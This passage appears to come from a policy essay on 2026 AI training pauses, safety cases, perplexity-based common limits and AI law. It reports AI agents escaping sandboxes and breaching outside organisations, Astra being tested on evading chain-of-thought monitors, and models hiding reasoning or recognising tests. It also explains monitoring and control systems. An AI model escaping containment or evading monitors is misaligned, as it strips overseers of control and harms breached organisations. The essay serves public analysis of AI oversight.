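Anthropic also disclosed, in a post of 31 August titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The timing suggests that these incidents were the main cause of the stoppages.

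The table sorts the pauses by cause. Several had more than one cause, because in August OpenAI was dealing with both the July attack and Astra's test results.

| Pause | Dates | Cause | What the written rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops leading models from executing code or reaching the internet in its research clusters | From July, with some work resuming fairly quickly | Incident | A duty to review safeguards that fail, but no duty to pause |
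| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Mainly the incident | The same |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of its new security requirements | From 7 August | Written capability threshold | A duty to protect the model during development, and a definition of the danger |
| OpenAI holds its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Incident and threshold together | A reason to wait, but no published condition for restarting |
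| OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Incident | A duty to review safeguards that fail |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September | Management's judgement of test results | A general condition for release, but no named threshold |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses some training environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Probably incidents | Freedom to pause, which the company had spelled out in April |

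The written rule helped most on 7 August. OpenAI had defined the threshold sixteen months earlier, so it didn't have to argue about whether these abilities were serious enough to justify action. It announced its conclusion within a day, before it was sure. OpenAI had also already written into the Framework that the danger began during development. Without that provision, a company might have waited to act until it was ready to release the model, as Meta's rule on deployment would allow.

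The Framework required much less after incidents. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it promises to check the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI deserves credit for going beyond that promise when it paused after the July and September escapes, but it could have done much less without breaking its word.

GPT-6.1 Astra falls between these cases. The Framework lists claims that OpenAI might make to show that a model will not cause severe harm by itself, including that the model consistently understands and follows instructions that rule out such harm. If Reuters' account is right, OpenAI could not have made that claim with confidence. But the list is only illustrative, so the company could have relied on other protections, such as monitoring, and released the model. Its decision not to do so is some evidence that it showed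 restraint when no threshold required it.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that suspending training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

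If the hold on the largest run began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, it lasted 39 days. The 11 days in September bring the total to about 50. In that time, rivals whose effective compute kept growing at 15x a year would have increased it by about 45%, and a company with a three-month lead would have lost a little over half of that lead. This rough estimate probably overstates the loss, because OpenAI continued smaller runs and other research throughout the summer.

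Monitoring continually uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) that it monitors. The estimate varies a good deal from one task to another and covers only the monitored work, so Constantin's phrase "a fifth of the machine" wrongly suggests a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. Even if the 20% overhead applied to everything, it would put a company about 25 days behind a rival that did no monitoring, at the same 15x growth rate. That gap would not grow while the overhead stayed at 20%.

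These drawbacks are real, but small compared with those of the pause described in the planning critique. A safeguard that takes three years to build could require a 28-month pause, about 17 times as long as the 50 days.

### From thresholds to safety cases

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would change the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) called this an admission that the company's rulebook was outdated. OpenAI wrote more mildly that it needed a broader approach that would build on the Framework and extend beyond it. It was now changing the rules for Critical models after it had one, or very nearly had one, a situation that in 2025 it had expected to avoid.

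It was also unclear who would do the work. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI published guidelines for the new approach on 28 September, while its most capable models were still on hold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case of the kind that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

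The documentation would cover how a developer trains a model to behave, how it contains the model and how it watches it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the recommended measures:

- Developers should track how often models recognise that someone is testing them, and set levels at which this blocks a run.
- Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, to avoid training models to evade the monitors that read it.
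- Developers should attack their own sandboxes with models from their current training runs, after a safety analysis, to find the gaps first.
- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. These reviewers might include the head of the research group, the head of security and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

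Under a capability threshold, work continues until a test gives warning, but a safety case requires the developer to argue before each run that it is safe, whether or not the model is near a threshold. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had asked for something like this in 2023, when they wanted to put the burden of proof on developers. A safety case also comes closer to the demand for a plan than anything in the 2025 Framework, because the company has to write down why it expects a run to be safe, which at least lets colleagues criticize a weak argument.

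But the readers who can reject the argument all work for OpenAI. An individual veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, though an employee who uses it would still be delaying a project that colleagues and investors want. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the internal use or release of models. They also don't solve the problem of measurement, since the developer no longer has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold but does have to decide whether an argument about a poorly understood system is good enough.

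By 18 November OpenAI had begun to put the guidelines into practice. It said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. The Insider reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety justification. A central system called Control Room can stop a task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, it blocks the models until someone restores it. This already applied to OpenAI's most advanced research models.

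OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Framework by then. It was therefore applying stricter rules than its published ones, and it could relax them without changing any public commitment.

### Did the warning come before the harm?

The first of the four conditions for leaving safeguards until later is a measurable warning before the harm. OpenAI's Framework was designed to give that warning, but OpenAI had never rated a model Critical when its agents broke into another company's systems in July.

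The Framework had warned of something like this, noting that a model with High cyber capability that could also act by itself for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitors, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. But OpenAI had placed long-range autonomy among its research categories, which had no thresholds. At High, it required protection against misaligned models only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is arguable whether a test counts as deployment. Dangerous models therefore had some of their weakest supervision during the evaluations meant to identify them.

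Business Today reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from the attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI expects staff to pause a suspicious run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. Under those rules, staff would have stopped the agents more than a day before the breach.

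Replaying a known attack is an easy test, since the engineers built the new system knowing what had gone wrong. The September escape is better evidence. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. The warning came after containment had failed but before any reported harm. OpenAI had only needed to extend its monitoring to the places where the models were working, and it had done so within weeks.

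Supporters of thresholds can fairly object that the events of July did not test thresholds for their intended purpose. OpenAI designed the Critical level to warn of harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the Hugging Face breach was far less serious. On this view, the breach was a warning of worse to come. The advocate who defended these policies most strongly in 2023 thought people were more likely to ignore a warning than to receive none, but OpenAI acted on this one.

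That answer holds as long as small failures precede large ones and someone can see them. OpenAI's findings about Astra's chain of thought are a reason not to assume this. The results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and overall it found Astra better behaved than its predecessor. But if later models hide more of their reasoning, an alert like the one that took 15 minutes in September might come much later or not at all.

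### Stopping under pressure, or stopping after harm

The events of 2026 partly refute the many critics who doubted in 2023 that a company would ever stop for safety while its rivals continued. OpenAI held back its largest training run, gave up computing power, and shelved a release planned for the next month. On 7 August it slowed Astra because of something it could not rule out, although the model had caused no known harm. Karnofsky had feared that a pause on such evidence would look like a false alarm, but three and a half weeks later OpenAI confirmed the rating.

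A less favourable reading is that companies pause only after something has gone wrong, and only for weeks. OpenAI's longest holds followed the Hugging Face attack, its September halt followed another escape, and Anthropic's pauses came after its models breached three organisations. Even the Astra decision came less than four weeks after the attack, when OpenAI was already rebuilding its security and under public scrutiny. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have paused Astra without the attack. Anthropic's later six-week delay, which the company did not attribute to any incident, may be the exception.

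The evidence on what caused the pauses supports the less favourable reading. The evidence on their length supports it less strongly, because a short pause may only mean that the work was quick. Engineers already knew how to isolate networks and extend monitoring, and they did much of this within weeks, although the September escape showed that they had missed something. A company that pauses until it has finished such work has kept its promise, even if the pause is brief.

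No company is yet known to have paused because it lacked a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. The closest case is OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra. If the reported reason is right, the problem is the model's behavior, which stronger sandboxes would contain but not correct. On 18 November, seven weeks after the first reports, OpenAI was still citing the model as one it had held back.

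## November 2026: proposals for limits that bind every developer

A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals while it waits. If its rivals had to wait for the same safeguard, everyone would still lose income and the benefits of better AI, but no company would fall behind the others by waiting, and escape clauses would no longer serve a purpose.

Such a condition has to cover every developer near the frontier, and each developer has to be able to verify that the others are complying. If the companies would all rather hold back together than race, an agreement with good verification may be enough without penalties. But Karnofsky expected some companies to see their rivals' caution as a chance to overtake them, and those companies would stop only if forced to.

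### Pausing together, from 2023 to mid-2026

In September 2023, the month of the first responsible scaling policy, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI published *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposed a version for developers to adopt together. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed a set of tests, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would resume only after studying the capability and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to enforce this, including public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor and a law. They warned that the scheme might violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

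The scheme gives a leading company a better reason to report a bad result, because the report stops its rivals as well. But the rivals have reason to doubt the report, since the leader could stop everyone with a false alarm, so someone outside the company would have to check the test.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give that job to governments. Otto Barten's group, the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed it in 2024, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten developed it in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Countries would agree on a training compute threshold above which developers face strict oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes would then audit the models and the developers' security and governance, and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Compute is easy to count, so there would be little dispute about which models to inspect.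 The institutes would still have to judge when a risk had become unacceptable, with the same inconclusive evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI struggled with in 2025.

In June 2026, four months after it deleted its own promise to pause, Anthropic called for an option to pause. Such an option would not require any developer to stop, but creating it would mean working out how to verify a pause before one was needed.

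### A common limit on prediction

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a threshold that every developer could measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Later techniques such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly make use of those abilities. On this view, anyone tracking how fast AI is advancing should look at how well models predict text.

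Pachocki expects AI systems to speed up this stage. Researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and he thinks AI could find enough of them to start a rapid series of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027". He also expects AI to help with monitoring and alignment, but not enough for that work to keep pace. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's measurements already improved steeply in 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

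He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, and to stay below each one until they have made a specific advance in understanding and monitoring what their models do. One example would be a new method to replace the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He also wants shared norms for testing such a model and attacking its safety case, in place before anyone uses it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

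Pachocki's limit would be an if-then commitment triggered by a level of general ability beyond which he expects new and important capabilities, without knowing what they will be. Earlier thresholds were based on particular dangers, such as help with bioweapons, and developers struggled to tell whether a model posed them.

### How perplexity works

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, a tester takes a text the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with recorded probabilities p₁ to p_N:

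log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower values mean better predictions. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as cross-entropy loss, the number that developers try to drive down during pretraining.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, which has a natural logarithm of about −4.61. The log-perplexity is 4.61 divided by 4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is about 3.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the last token a probability of 0.4 and the other tokens the same probabilities as before, log-perplexity falls to 0.80 and perplexity to 2.2.

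OpenAI published its own scores on a fixed set of company code that it had kept out of training. The table converts them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Reason usefully step by step |
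| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Settle long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown; Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

The differences look small because each is an average over a great many tokens, most of which are easy to guess.

Perplexity has some clear advantages as a trigger over the tests developers use for biology or cyberattacks. It needs no volunteers or expert graders. A developer can calculate it at any point during pretraining, so a run would not pass the limit unnoticed between scheduled tests, as it could under Anthropic's 2023 policy. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a cap on compute misses. One METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, preferred it to compute because much of the recent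 acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz quotes this comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and agrees that the measure is highly useful.

However, the score has no fixed connection to any particular danger. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can show the fall to 0.76 caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. Developers could therefore agree on exactly when a model had reached 0.70 and still not know whether a limit at that level came too late.

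### Why the scores are hard to compare

Developers divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose OpenAI's method splits a text into 100 tokens and its model scores 0.80 per token, a total of 80. If another company's method splits the text into 130 tokens and its model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 80, but the score is 80 divided by 130, or 0.62. The second model would appear to be well past a limit of 0.68 although it is no better.

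Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that adjusting for this is not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal. They are right that the adjustment is easy. Testers can divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, which does not depend on the tokens, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested. Davidmanheim's complaint was partly that a company that wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them.

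The choice of text is harder to settle, because developers train on different mixtures and a model trained on more code will predict code better. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection to OpenAI's graph. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly answers it. He tested models with public weights on web text, code and other material, and found that the choice barely changed his main result.

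Microsoft showed that a direct comparison is possible by scoring its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own test text. The model scored 0.819, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it publish a result on a private dataset. Other outsiders have no such access and cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

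Some of that secrecy is necessary, because if OpenAI published the test text, developers could train on it and the scores would be meaningless. An independent body could keep a secret text and run each company's model on it, but every developer would have to let the body use its most valuable unreleased models.

A company could also deliberately make its score look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. A subtler change would also work. If a model with a true score of 0.68 gave one token in every thousand a probability of 10⁻³⁰, each of those tokens would add about 69 to the total, raising the average to 0.75. Only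 someone who could see the individual probabilities, and not just the published average, would notice. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

### The progress that perplexity misses

Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. The most serious is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict perfectly, and nobody knows how low that floor is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability.

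OpenAI's history shows that a limit on pretraining would still allow much progress. Mowshowitz observes that on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built most of its models of that period, probably including the GPT-5 reasoning model that it treated as High in biology.

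Ivanov tried to measure the gap using 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's general ability from its base model's perplexity and its release date. He measured ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, the models still gained 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best public-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most slow progress to about half its normal rate, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

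He warns that the result may not hold for the leading private models. If a cap closed off pretraining, companies would probably spend more on the methods it left open, and progress at a fixed perplexity might speed up. Even so, he thinks halving the speed of progress would be better than doing nothing.

Stein-Perlman opposes limiting how capable models may become without also limiting research. Companies would keep finding better algorithms under such a limit, so progress would leap forward when it ended or when someone stole the algorithms. He would rather cap the compute companies may use. His second choice is to make them wait before using new models.

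### Two posts on the last day of November

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted his idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

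Their second principle is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to measure these thresholds by perplexity and other evaluations. The criteria for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) explains that shared standards would spare cautious companies the kind of competitive disadvantage OpenAI faced because of its September pause.

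Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. They want every frontier developer to make the same commitment. This commitment has no escape clause, but they did not describe how a company would know that it was about to surrender control. Diario TI adds, citing The Next Web, that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Nor did they give governments a specific role.

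A few hours earlier, Dario Amodei had published his own proposal, outlining a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In September, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI developers must slow down so that risk prevention has time to keep up. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not do so safely.

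His law would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

- **Risk assessments:** a company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
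- **Embedded evaluators:** outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in large banks.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** for the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing:** regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

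The pacing principle would write an if-then commitment into law and have a public agency choose the condition that triggers it. This addresses the complaint that companies set and revise their own thresholds. But Amodei proposed no specific values, and the agency would have to decide how much extra safety matches a given increase in capability, which nobody yet knows how to measure. Amodei praised OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic says it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

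The speed limit partly avoids this problem because it starts whenever a company finishes a much more capable model, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The wait gives time for testing, although the company can keep using its older models for research.

### What Anthropic would do alone

Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments. The company delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work.

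Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time.

The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and competition may explain the difference. A rival whose effective compute grows 15x a year gains about 11% in 14 days, but between 56% and 95% in 60 to 90 days. A company that waits loses less than this, since only its newest model is unavailable and only for some kinds of research. But the comparison suggests that a company can be much more cautious when its rivals must be equally cautious.

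In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was nearly speechless at the offer. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. He now thought 85 km/h would have been fairer, and he wants the car to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI starts to improve itself, six more generations of Claude would pass before it reaches a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

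Anthropic's new shareholders may make voluntary restraint harder. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) dates the company's stock market debut to 19 November, eleven days before the essay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its registration document for the listing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Amodei then announced a delay and a waiting period for Anthropic's own models.

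Mowshowitz adds that the company could not easily publish its perplexity scores before 14 December, when the quiet period after the listing ends. Investors might also sue over the figures missing from the document. He thinks the company had good reasons to sell shares but regrets that it is now harder to be open about safety.

Mowshowitz's broader criticism is that Amodei's plan lacks effective enforcement. In his commentary on the essay, he wrote that he could not see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. Major developers already test their models and have outsiders test them, but those tests do not necessarily stop anything. He welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to embed evaluators, but said neither company has given the full access that employees have, because both have trade secrets to protect.

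He also says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if it could not. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined it. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so his answer would show how much his case for continuing depends on rivals.

### What the law already requires

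In November 2026, none of the main AI laws, whether in force or not yet in effect, required developers to stop when a model reached a specified dangerous capability. The table compares these laws.

| Text | Who sets capability thresholds | When a developer must hold a model back | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer, in a framework it must publish | When its own framework requires it | Incident reports to the state; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
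| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; a new state office |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer | As in California | Adds audits by third parties |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The developer; the strictest duties begin at a set amount of training compute | When the European Commission orders it | The Commission can evaluate models and impose fines |
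| EU code of practice, which companies may choose to sign | The developer | When it judges the risk unacceptable by its own criteria | The Commission monitors compliance |

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and must follow it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which partly answers the complaint that nothing holds companies to their word. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore lawfully replace a promise to pause with a weaker one, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

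A company can also keep its public promises separate from its legally binding ones. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is distinct from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed the ban and brought it close to California's law. Mowshowitz, in *AI #170*, describes the Illinois bill as a variation on the California and New York laws with added audits.

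The European rules come closest to a legal if-then commitment. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers that sign the safety part of the code of practice also agree to define risk tiers by what a model can do, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must act before a model reaches the market, and a regulator oversees their compliance. However, the developers write the criteria themselves, and a developer that refuses to sign can try to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

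Amodei's law would instead give the decision to an agency that could block a training run. He wants the law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports, because an American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose models are generally six to twelve months behind. If American models stopped advancing and Chinese developers kept their present pace, they would catch up within a year.

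The chances of such a law improved in November. The Straits Times reports that the Democrats' sweeping midterm victories could renew efforts to write AI safety rules, and that some lawmakers are discussing a dedicated Senate committee. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, so for a bill that let an agency stop a training run to become law, he would probably have to sign it against his stated position, or Congress would have to override his veto.
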